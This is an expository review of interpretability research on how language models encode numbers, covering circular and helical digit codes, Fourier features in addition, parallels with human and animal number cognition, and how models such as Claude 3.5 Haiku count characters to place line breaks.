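A network can store a remainder as an angle on a circle. On a circle of period T, each step from one number to the next turns the angle by 360/T degrees, so the numbers return to their starting point after T steps. The number n then has the coordinates

( cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) )

and each circle takes up two directions in the hidden state. The table places 47 and 25 on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 and then adds their angles.

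| Period | Remainder of 47 | Angle of 47 | Angle of 25 | Sum of the angles | Remainder of 47 + 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | 2 |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | 90° | 259.2° | 72 |

On the circle of period 10, each digit takes up 36°. The two angles add up to 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, so the sum ends in 2. The full turn corresponds to the carry, which this circle doesn't represent.

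The circle of period 100 gives the whole answer, 72, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 2° would produce the wrong number. Combining it with the circle of period 10, which gives the last digit, makes the code more robust. If the reading of 259.2° could be off by up to 10° in either direction, the sum could be any whole number from 70 to 74, and the last digit, 2, identifies it as 72.

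### A circle for each digit

Models' mistakes are one sign of such a code. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to add several numbers. When the correct answer was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

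Levy and Geva also asked the model to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. An observer who follows Weber's law with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would be right 51% of the time when comparing 521 with 524 and over 99% of the time when comparing 321 with 721. The model's errors on this task therefore show no distance effect.

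Levy and Geva trained probes to map the hidden state at a number's last token to one circle per digit. On held-out numbers, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases were right no more than about 20% of the time, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole number gave the exact value less than 1% of the time. Llama has a token for every number up to 999, while Mistral reads one digit at a time, so the digit code does not depend on the tokenizer splitting numbers into digits. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar circular layout of digits in the deeper layers of Gemma, which also reads single digits.

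A circle for the tens digit is hard to distinguish from a smooth circle of period 100. The number 47 sits at 144° on the tens-digit circle and at 169.2° on the smooth one. The gap grows from 0° for 40 to 32.4° for 49. A probe that turned the smooth circle back by 16.2° would read every tens digit correctly, although an error of 2° could cause a misreading. So a digit probe can be highly accurate even if the model does not have a separate circle for each digit.

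Levy and Geva also edited the digit code while Llama solved problems of the form "x + 0 =". They moved one digit of x to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time and came close to it about half the time. Editing the state along a linear number scale produced the intended number in fewer than 1% of cases. The digit code therefore affects the answer, but the low rate of exact changes suggests that the model also represents the number in other forms, or had passed it on to later tokens before the edit.

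Levy and Geva suggest that representing numbers digit by digit makes arithmetic more robust to noise. A 1% error in the magnitude 120 turns it into about 121, whereas a 1% error in each digit is too small to change any of them. Animals can tolerate being off by one when they estimate the size of a set that large, but the same error would make an exact sum wrong.

### How models use the circles to add

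Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested what periodic codes contribute to addition. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to 99.7% accuracy on sums of up to 520. They then examined the scores that each part of the network gives to every possible answer, using a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of values into waves of different periods.

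For 15 + 93, a wave of period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers, and a wave of period 10 raises those of 98, 108 and 118 together. These fast waves give the answer's remainders when divided by 2 and 10. Much slower waves raise the scores of all numbers near 108, which gives the answer's approximate size. The sum of the waves peaks at 108.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones, which have periods of about ten or less. They did this separately for attention and for the blocks that follow it. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

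| Waves removed | From attention | From the following blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The two kinds of removal also led to different mistakes. Without slow waves in the blocks after attention, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. This is strong evidence that the model combines an approximate magnitude with exact remainders, because damaging either one produces the errors expected from its role.

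This model learned its periodic code from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-2 on addition from scratch, it reached 54% accuracy. With fixed number embeddings from a model trained on text, it reached 100% in all five runs.

#### The helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined the circles with a straight line to form what they call a helix, which rises as it turns, like a spiral staircase. Each number n has nine coordinates: n itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A fitted matrix turns these nine values into a prediction of the hidden state.

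They tested the helix on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the helix's reconstruction of the hidden state for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose.

| Replacement state | Rise in the correct answer's score |
|---|---|
| Actual hidden state | 8.34 |
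| Helix (line and circles) | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Smooth polynomial curve | 3.09 |

The circles account for most of the effect, and adding the line improves the result only slightly. Like the line, however, the circle of period 100 carries magnitude, because it changes slowly across the numbers from 0 to 99 used in the experiment. A smooth curve, which can represent magnitude but not last digits, restores less than 40% of the effect.

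Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the addition through GPT-J in three steps. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of both numbers to the last token. The blocks after attention in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. They could not find the operation that adds the angles. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, as in

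cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and they only conjecture that the network does something equivalent.

The evidence for the helix also covers a limited range. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the formula only to numbers below 100, so that every answer was a single token. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The helix of the sum explained less of the computation in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they studied. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the first nine principal components worked better than the helix, so these tasks probably depend on information the helix leaves out.

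### Shared codes across models

A probe designed to find a smooth scale can miss most of the information in a periodic code. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, therefore built a probe from sine and cosine waves and applied it to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. The probe identified numbers left out of its training with near-perfect accuracy in most Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Its accuracy on shuffled embeddings was zero.

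In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the wave pattern reduced the model's error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. But OLMo 2 32B made errors on only 0.05% of additions, even though its embeddings had no clear wave pattern. A model can therefore add accurately without periodic embeddings, although it might build a periodic code in later layers.

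A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), compared models from the same three families. The 63 strongest wave frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in every model, while embeddings of other tokens showed no such agreement. A wave-based probe could also decode numbers from the hidden states of ordinary sentences, usually with over 90% accuracy. Probes trained on one layer mostly worked on others, except the first and last layers.

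For long numbers, the probe also recovered the preceding chunk of digits from the last token's hidden state with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

Štefánik and colleagues also shifted hidden states towards the wave pattern of the correct answer when a model was about to make a mistake. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. Because the researchers supplied the correct answer, the experiment shows that the pattern can influence the output, but not that a faulty pattern caused the original mistakes.

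The claim that the code is universal needs some qualification. Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, and so excluded the known exception, OLMo 2 32B. The agreement in frequencies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because text alone can produce it.

### Periodic patterns without readable remainders

In *Convergent Evolution*, Deqing Fu and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to number embeddings from many systems, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek V3, language models with other designs, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. All of them had unusually strong waves at periods 2, 5 and 10.

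The same spikes appeared when Fu and colleagues replaced each number's embedding with a single value, the number's frequency in the training text. A preference for round numbers among writers could explain this, because it would make frequencies rise at every multiple of ten. A model that had learned only how common each number is would therefore have periodic embeddings.

The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could read remainders from the embeddings of networks with about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same web text. They scored the probe on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. At period 10, the transformer scored 85, which means the probe identified the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates a running memory as it processes text, scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored at chance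 even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

#### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains the difference. They group the numbers by last digit and average the embeddings within each of the ten groups. The total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers measures how far apart these averages are. If it is zero, the averages coincide and the probe, a logistic regression, stays at chance. The probe can therefore read the last digit only if there is a spike.

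But a spike does not guarantee readable digits, because it does not measure the spread within each group. Suppose the embedding is a single value, the last digit plus the number formed by the remaining digits. Then 47 becomes 7 + 4 = 11, as do 38 and 29, so no probe could tell their last digits apart. The average still rises steadily from the group ending in 0 to the group ending in 9, which produces a strong spike. The LSTM has the same problem in many dimensions, since its groups have different averages but overlap heavily.

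This result weakens any argument based on spikes alone, including one based on the shared frequencies that Štefánik and colleagues found. It does not weaken the evidence from their probes, which worked on new numbers, or from the experiments in which Zhou and colleagues changed the model's answers by removing waves.

#### What the model needs from text

To find out how the transformer learns readable remainders, Fu and colleagues removed different kinds of information from its training text. The spikes hardly changed across conditions, but the probe's score at period 10 changed a great deal.

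| Training text | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most two numbers in each sequence | 53 |
| Sequences cut to 8 tokens | 52 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Sequences cut to 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 29 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

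Swapping numbers between sequences preserves the order of neighbouring numbers but breaks their link with the surrounding words. The score then drops sharply, which shows that the words around a number help the model learn its last digit. Other numbers in the same sequence also help, since the score rises from 45 to 77 when a sequence can contain eight numbers instead of one.

The network's design and training method also matter. Adding shortcuts that carry information past each layer let the LSTM learn readable remainders. Changing the transformer's optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, lowered its score from 85 to 72.

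The periods come from the way people write numbers. Probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance in the models trained on text. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on addition in base 15, the readable periods were 3, 5 and 15. In base 10, training on addition of numbers with up to nine digits reliably produced periods of 2, 5 and 10. The longer numbers span several three-digit tokens, so to get each token of the answer, the network has to add and then drop any multiple of 1,000. Training on additions in which every number fitted into one token did not reliably produce a periodic code.

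An animal that has never learned numerals does not use a base or carry digits, so it cannot develop a periodic code in either of these ways.

### Effects of the written form on magnitude

The digits of a number can also interfere with judgements of its size. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a logarithmic measure of numerical distance and with edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1, the same as between 100 and 101.

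On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. When the prompt marked the numbers as text, using the programming notation str(), the share explained by edit distance rose to 31% and the share explained by numerical distance fell to 41%. Marking them as integers reduced the share explained by edit distance to 16%.

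Marjieh and colleagues then tested whether this mixture affects a practical choice. In one example, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the tube with more matching digits in 37% of three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit problems. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11% and 19%, and GPT-4o in less than 1% at either length.

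A periodic code could contribute to these errors. Because 785 and 685 differ by 100, they have the same position on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. A model that measured closeness on those circles would choose 685. Marjieh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and matching digits would lead to the same choice.

The problem persists in some newer systems. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that recent text-embedding models track the overlap between number strings more closely than numerical distance. Larger models did not necessarily do better.

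#### Boundaries where numbers gain a digit

The written form also stretches the number scale at certain points. Cacioli found that 9 and 10 were farther apart in the hidden states of six models than a logarithmic scale predicts. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as nearby steps. Whether two numbers lay on opposite sides of this boundary explained 5 to 27% of the variation in distance that the logarithmic scale left unexplained.

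Adding a jump at 100 raised the correlation with the measured distances by 0.16 to 0.48, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 for a jump at 10. A jump at 150 improved the fit by no more than 0.04. The step from 149 to 150 changes the tens digit but not the number of digits, so the number of digits seems to matter more than the start of a new decade.

Cacioli also tested a boundary in meaning, between hot and cold temperatures, and found no extra distance across it. In another control, he gave the models invented words such as "glorp" and told them the order. The hidden states followed that order, but the jump at an arbitrary boundary was several times smaller than for actual numbers.

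Four of the models compared numbers almost perfectly, so their errors could not show whether the boundary at 10 had an effect. But their confidence, measured as the difference between the scores of the two answers, was higher for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary than for pairs on the same side with a similar ratio. In Llama, pushing the hidden state across the boundary changed this confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16, even though the jump in the geometry was clearer at layer 16.

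### How people read multi-digit numbers

People who know numerals also process the digits separately. The best-known evidence is the unit-decade compatibility effect, which Nuerk, Weger and Willmes reported in 2001. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* illustrates it with the pairs 42 and 57, and 47 and 62. The numbers in each pair differ by 15, and the tens digits alone show which is larger. The larger number also has the larger units digit in the first pair, but it has the smaller one in the second. People are slower and make more mistakes on pairs of the second kind, even when researchers match the two kinds for linear and logarithmic distance, so a single number scale cannot explain the difference.

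The influence of the units depends on the task. *Cognitive control in number processing* describes experiments in which the compatibility effect grew when more of the other pairs shared a tens digit, such as 53 and 58. Those pairs can be compared only by their units, so people apparently pay more attention to the units throughout the task.

Magnitude still matters in the same tasks. *Age-related effects in magnitude and place-value processing* found distance and compatibility effects in every number range it tested, including four-digit numbers. *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies* describes a hybrid model in which people process the whole magnitude and the individual digits in parallel. *Object-based neglect in number processing* suggests that notation also makes number tasks harder when they cross a decade boundary.

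Spoken number words also influence how people compare written numerals. In French, the word for 72 means "sixty-twelve". Janssen, Knops and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Whisper Their Names*, asked 60 French speakers to compare two-digit numerals. They showed the usual compatibility effect and a second compatibility effect based on the structure of the number words, although the task used only digits.

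These findings fit Dehaene's triple-code model, in which people represent numbers as written digits, as words and as magnitudes, with different brain systems for each. Language models also combine magnitude with information about digits, but they seem to separate the formats less strictly. Levy and Geva report that their digit probes, trained only on numerals, also work on number words.

The human digit code and the circles in models also seem to differ in form. The compatibility effect implies that people register which units digit is larger, so 0 and 9 should be far apart in the human code, whereas they are neighbours on a circle of period 10. A useful experiment would give models compatible and incompatible number pairs and measure their confidence, as Cacioli did at digit boundaries. If the units digits affected confidence in the same way as in people, the models would have to be ordering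 the digits by size as well as storing them on a circle.

### Two codes in one hidden state

A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a model can represent a number on a compressed scale in some directions and on circles in others. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a number encoder that does this by design. It sums a logarithmic term, waves whose periods are powers of ten, and a marker for the sign.

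A small example shows how the two codes combine. Suppose that one direction holds ln n and two others hold a circle of period 10 with a radius of 0.3. If the directions are at right angles, the distance d between the states for n and m is given by

d² = (ln n − ln m)² + 4 × 0.3² × sin²(π(n − m)/10)

| Pair | Distance on the scale | Distance on the circle | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 48 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
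| 47 and 52 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 47 and 57 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 47 and 470 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 2.35 |

In this example, 47 is about as close to 57 as to 48, and much further from 52. Over wider ranges, the scale accounts for most of the distance between numbers, because their distance on the circle can never exceed 0.6. The circle also lets a later layer tell 47 from 48, which are almost in the same place on the scale.

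Each method of measurement therefore tends to reveal one code and hide the other.

| Method | Compressed scale | Periodic code |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between numbers over a wide range | Dominates the result | Contributes little |
| First principal component | Often visible | Usually hidden |
| Linear probe for the value or its logarithm | Gives a rough value | Mostly missed |
| Fourier transform over consecutive numbers | Adds to the slow waves | Produces spikes, which may reflect only token frequencies |
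| Probe for remainders or angles, tested on new numbers | Contributes little | Shows which remainders are readable |

This explains why Zhu and colleagues could recover only rough values from hidden states while Kadlčík and colleagues recovered exact numbers from embeddings. It also explains why the study that measured distances between numbers from 1 to 1,000 found a smooth logarithmic scale and little sign of circles. A model can encode value linearly and also have the encoding that Kadlčík and colleagues found, though they present their result as contradicting a linear one.

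Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, gave Qwen2.5-Math sentences about the numbers 1 to 9. In the same hidden states, they found one direction that tracks magnitude and another that separates odd from even numbers. The angle between them was 88.8°, so moving along one direction hardly changes the position along the other. Parity needs only one direction because whole numbers on a circle of period 2 fall at two opposite points.

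The near-right angle between the magnitude and parity directions is weaker evidence of a special arrangement than it may seem, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart. The odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 also have the same average, 5, so magnitude would not tilt the parity direction. Hu and colleagues found a smaller angle, 68.8°, between magnitude and the direction separating primes from composites. A smaller angle is expected there because the primes from 2 to 9 average 4.25 and the composites average 6.75.

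## Keeping a running count

A numeral or an array of dots presents a number all at once, but when items arrive one after another, an animal or a network has to keep a running count. The standard explanation for how animals do this is an accumulator, a store that gains a roughly fixed amount with every item. A transformer has no single store that it updates from one token to the next, yet some language models track the number of characters in a line closely enough to break the line in the right place.

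### The accumulator model

*A Mode Control Model of Counting and Timing Processes* (Meck and Church, 1983) proposed that rats count and time with the same mechanism. A pacemaker emits pulses, and a switch lets them through to an accumulator. The rat compares the total with totals it remembers from earlier rewarded trials. When the rat times a sound, the switch lets pulses through for as long as the sound lasts. When it counts sounds, the switch lets pulses through for a short, fixed period at the start of each sound.

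Meck and Church trained ten rats to press one lever after two bursts of noise spread over two seconds, and another after eight bursts spread over eight seconds. The rats could have learned either the number or the duration, so the researchers tested them by holding one at four and varying the other. The rats switched levers at about 4.0 bursts and 4.1 seconds, close to the geometric mean of 2 and 8, which is 4, not the ordinary average, 5. The model fitted both sets of choices with the same noise, a standard deviation of about a quarter of the total.

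Two separate mechanisms could happen to be equally precise, so Meck and Church also gave the rats methamphetamine, which seems to speed up the internal clock. The switching point fell by 7% for number and 9% for duration. A faster pacemaker explains both shifts, because more pulses reach the accumulator each time the switch lets them through.

Another experiment measured how much time is equivalent to one count. Six other rats learned to tell a two-second noise from a four-second one, and then heard series of 10 to 20 one-second bursts. Even the shortest series contained ten seconds of noise, so a rat timing the noise should always have chosen "long". Instead, the rats switched from "short" to "long" at about 14 bursts, whereas with single noises they switched at 2.84 seconds. Each burst therefore had the same effect as about 200 milliseconds of continuous noise.

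To produce scalar variability, the model assumes that the pacemaker's speed varies between trials but stays constant within each one. If the pacemaker runs 10% fast, every item adds 10% too much, so the error grows in proportion to the count. If each item instead contributed an independent error with standard deviation s, the errors would partly cancel, and the total after n items would have a standard deviation of only s√n. With an error of 0.25 per item, the total after 16 items would be off by about 1 if the errors were independent and by about 4 if all the items shared the same error.

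*Timescale Invariance in the Pacemaker-Accumulator Family of Timing Models* explains that scalar expectancy theory, the dominant accumulator model, also builds Weber's law into the decision, where the animal compares totals by their ratio. These models therefore assume Weber's law, and a system that counts by adding need not obey it.

### Neurons for items shown one at a time

Ditz and Nieder (2020), in *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, looked for the neurons behind such a count. They showed two crows one to four dots, either together or one by one, and the crows judged a second later whether a new display had the same number. Control trials changed the timing of the sequences so that the crows could not rely on total duration, how long each dot appeared or the rhythm. The two crows were right on 71% and 73% of trials when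 the dots appeared one by one, and on 78% and 84% when they appeared together.

Ditz and Nieder recorded 376 neurons in the crow counterpart of the prefrontal cortex. While the dots were appearing, 64 neurons were tuned to the number in a sequence and 45 to the number in an array. Only 13 neurons were in both groups (about 8 would be expected by chance), and they did not prefer the same number in both formats.

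During the delay, while the crows had to remember the number, 37 neurons were tuned to it whether the dots had appeared one after another or all at once. A classifier trained on these neurons' activity after sequences identified the number after arrays 43% of the time (chance is 25%), and it did no better on new sequences. The crows therefore seem to use separate neurons to perceive number in the two formats, but a shared code to remember it. According to Ditz and Nieder, recordings from the monkey parietal cortex also suggest that some neurons are tuned to number in only one format and others in both.

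The example neurons kept their tuning however many dots the sequence eventually contained, so a neuron tuned to two responds when the running count reaches two. A literal accumulator would become more active with every dot. The recordings do not rule out an accumulator, because subtracting one rising response from another can produce a peak, and the neurons with rising responses could be in another region. The tuned neurons seem to matter for the task, because their response to their preferred number in a sequence fell to 84% of its usual level when the crows made mistakes.

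### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a language model has to predict a newline token wherever the next word would not fit, although its input includes neither the line width nor the length of each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

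One example from Gurnee and colleagues has a line limit of 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, counting the space, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46.

#### Adding up token lengths

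The count begins in the first layer, mainly in five attention heads (units that work in parallel). For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the previous newline and outputs a low count. Further along, it spreads its attention over a stretch of recent tokens and outputs a higher count, based on an average of about four characters per token. It then adjusts this count according to whether those tokens are longer or shorter than average. Each head covers a different part of the line, and the sum of the five outputs predicts the true count with an R² of 0.93. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

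Unlike an accumulator, the first-layer heads recompute the count at every token from the tokens before it, so a mistake early in the line does not automatically carry over to every later total. Recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step, are closer to the animal model. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that learned to output as many tokens as they had just received. The recurrent ones kept a single count that rose during the input and fell back to zero during the output, while transformers reached the same accuracy with a different solution.

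#### A count on a curve

A linear probe after Haiku's first layers recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues found that the count is represented on a feature manifold, here a curve along which the count varies smoothly, rather than on the straight number line that the probe's accuracy might suggest. They averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, and six principal components captured 95% of the variation. In the first three components, the curve looks like a helix.

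They also broke the hidden states down with a dictionary, a second network trained to describe each state as a combination of a few features out of ten million. Ten of these features respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, so usually two are active at once. The ranges widen as the count grows. Together, the ten features can reconstruct the curve closely. Haiku's count is approximate, since probes trained to predict the exact count have a typical error of 5 characters.

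#### Sensing the end of the line

The newline tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line they end. The model compares the current count with this width to determine how much room is left, using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. A head attends strongly to an earlier token when a transformed version of the current hidden state matches a transformed version of that token's hidden state. In a boundary head, these transformations rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

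A single circle shows why this works. Place the count i at the angle θi and the width k at θk, and let the head turn every count forward by an angle φ. The match between the two is then

cos( θ(k − i) − φ )

which depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining. It peaks when k − i = φ/θ, so the same head can detect the approaching end of a line of any width. If the count and the width were single values on a straight scale, the head could only multiply them, and their product keeps growing with no peak near the end of the line.

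One boundary head is not enough because its response rises and then falls, so it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku has several heads that peak at different distances, and their combined output separates all the distances that matter. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variation in that output.

#### Fitting the next word

Near the end of the network, the characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. Gurnee and colleagues placed such a boundary using averaged hidden states and tested it on ordinary text. The boundary gave a true line break a higher score than a token without one 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word, since a correct count does not help if the model predicts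 "tin" and the text has "aluminum".

#### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing its six dimensions from an early layer. Prediction became much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. They then returned to the aluminum sentence and replaced the count of 42 with the average state for other counts, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a newline. Replacing the estimate of characters remaining had a similar effect. The substitutions use a single sentence, but the removal test covers many passages. Together they provide stronger causal evidence than exists for most of the number scales in language models.

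Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@" in lists of code changes, where it marks a new starting point for a line. As the account predicted, inserting "@@" into the aluminum sentence drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only moderate effects. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to be more disruptive.

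### Why the curve ripples

A curve that bends through a few dimensions can store 150 counts with all the states at a similar length and neighbours far enough apart to distinguish. On a straight scale with equal spacing, the state for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the state for 1, but transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden states, which removes differences in length. Giving every count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

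The cost is some confusion between distant counts. Ideally, the state for 40 would resemble the states for 38 and 42 and have nothing in common with the state for 90. A few dimensions cannot achieve this exactly. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with positions on a circle. For 150 positions in five dimensions, the best approximation to a very narrow peak keeps a constant and the two slowest waves. The similarity between positions d steps apart is then

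s(d) = ( 1 + 2 cos(2πd/150) + 2 cos(4πd/150) ) / 5

| Steps apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again, which gives the curve its ripples. Haiku's hidden states show the same pattern, so a probe for one count also responds weakly to counts some distance away. These false matches have little effect because attention gives the strongest match much more weight than weak ones. The ripples resemble the periodic codes for numerals, but their periods come from the range of counts rather than from base ten.

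### Place cells and the perception of number

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten count features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. They compare the features for the approaching end of a line to boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. In each case, a family of overlapping responses covers a continuous range. But neuroscientists record place cells one at a time, whereas the features are directions extracted by a second network. Individual units in Haiku may not respond this way. Similar features with similar widening ranges appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, so the pattern does not depend on one choice of dictionary.

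The comparison with number perception is based on this widening, which number-selective neurons also show. The similarity is suggestive, but Weber's law requires the error to grow in proportion to the count, and an overall error of 5 characters does not establish that. If the error did grow in proportion, and all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the Weber fraction would be about 0.06, compared with noise of 0.25 in Meck and Church's rats.

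The widening could also arise without a noisy number sense. Every line passes through a count of 10, but only long lines reach 140, so an efficient code would represent small counts more precisely. Length estimates based on an average number of characters per token also become less reliable over longer stretches.

### The same curve in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in models that anyone can examine. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a probe at each layer to predict the character count. The table gives the results for the best layer.

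| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variation in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

Most of these models have an ordered curve, but it is simpler than Haiku's and appears in later layers. Size does not explain which models can do the task. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20% of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64%. Sinii and Balagansky attribute this gap to differences in training text.

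They also fitted a period of about 155 to the helix in three of the models and noted that it matches the width of the lines. This match may partly result from the analysis, since the principal components of any smoothly changing sequence tend to look like waves with a period equal to the range examined. Repeating the analysis on text wrapped at a different width would show whether the period depends on the model. The probes also cannot show whether the models use the helix.

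Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three main dimensions of the curve at layer 5 sharply increased the error in the position of line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained one version of the model further on correct line breaks, and another only to pull its hidden states towards an ideal helix, without ever giving it correct answers.

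| Version of the model | Average error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix alone nearly halved the error, which supports the idea that the curve is involved in counting. However, the helix barely improved in the version with the best line breaks, and copying the helix from either trained version into the original reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other parts of the computation, such as how later layers read the count.

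The curve seems to form as a model learns the task. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks and found that a curve for the character count emerged abruptly when the predictions became accurate. Removing the dimensions that represented the count had no effect early in training, but hurt predictions more as the curve took shape.

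#### Counting down to a target

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) finds the same arrangement of two aligned curves in Llama 3.1 70B on a different task, such as writing a ten-word sentence that ends in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer respond at overlapping distances from the end, much like Haiku's boundary heads. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so the result is not a fully independent replication.

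The same heads work when the model infers the length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be just as long. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the ends of the first two strings with states from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

The heads also store lengths for different tasks on similar scales. The internal state for a given length in words is most similar to the state for a proportional length in characters or DNA letters. This resembles the fixed conversion of 200 milliseconds per count in rats. The parallel is limited because the language model result comes from comparing internal states, not from a test in which the model has to treat one unit as the other.

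The model almost always matched the target length exactly for sentences of up to ten words. Beyond that, its errors grew slowly, and at a target of 24 words the median error was just under 4 words. This growth is compatible with scalar variability, but it could also come from the difficulty of ending a long sentence on a required word.

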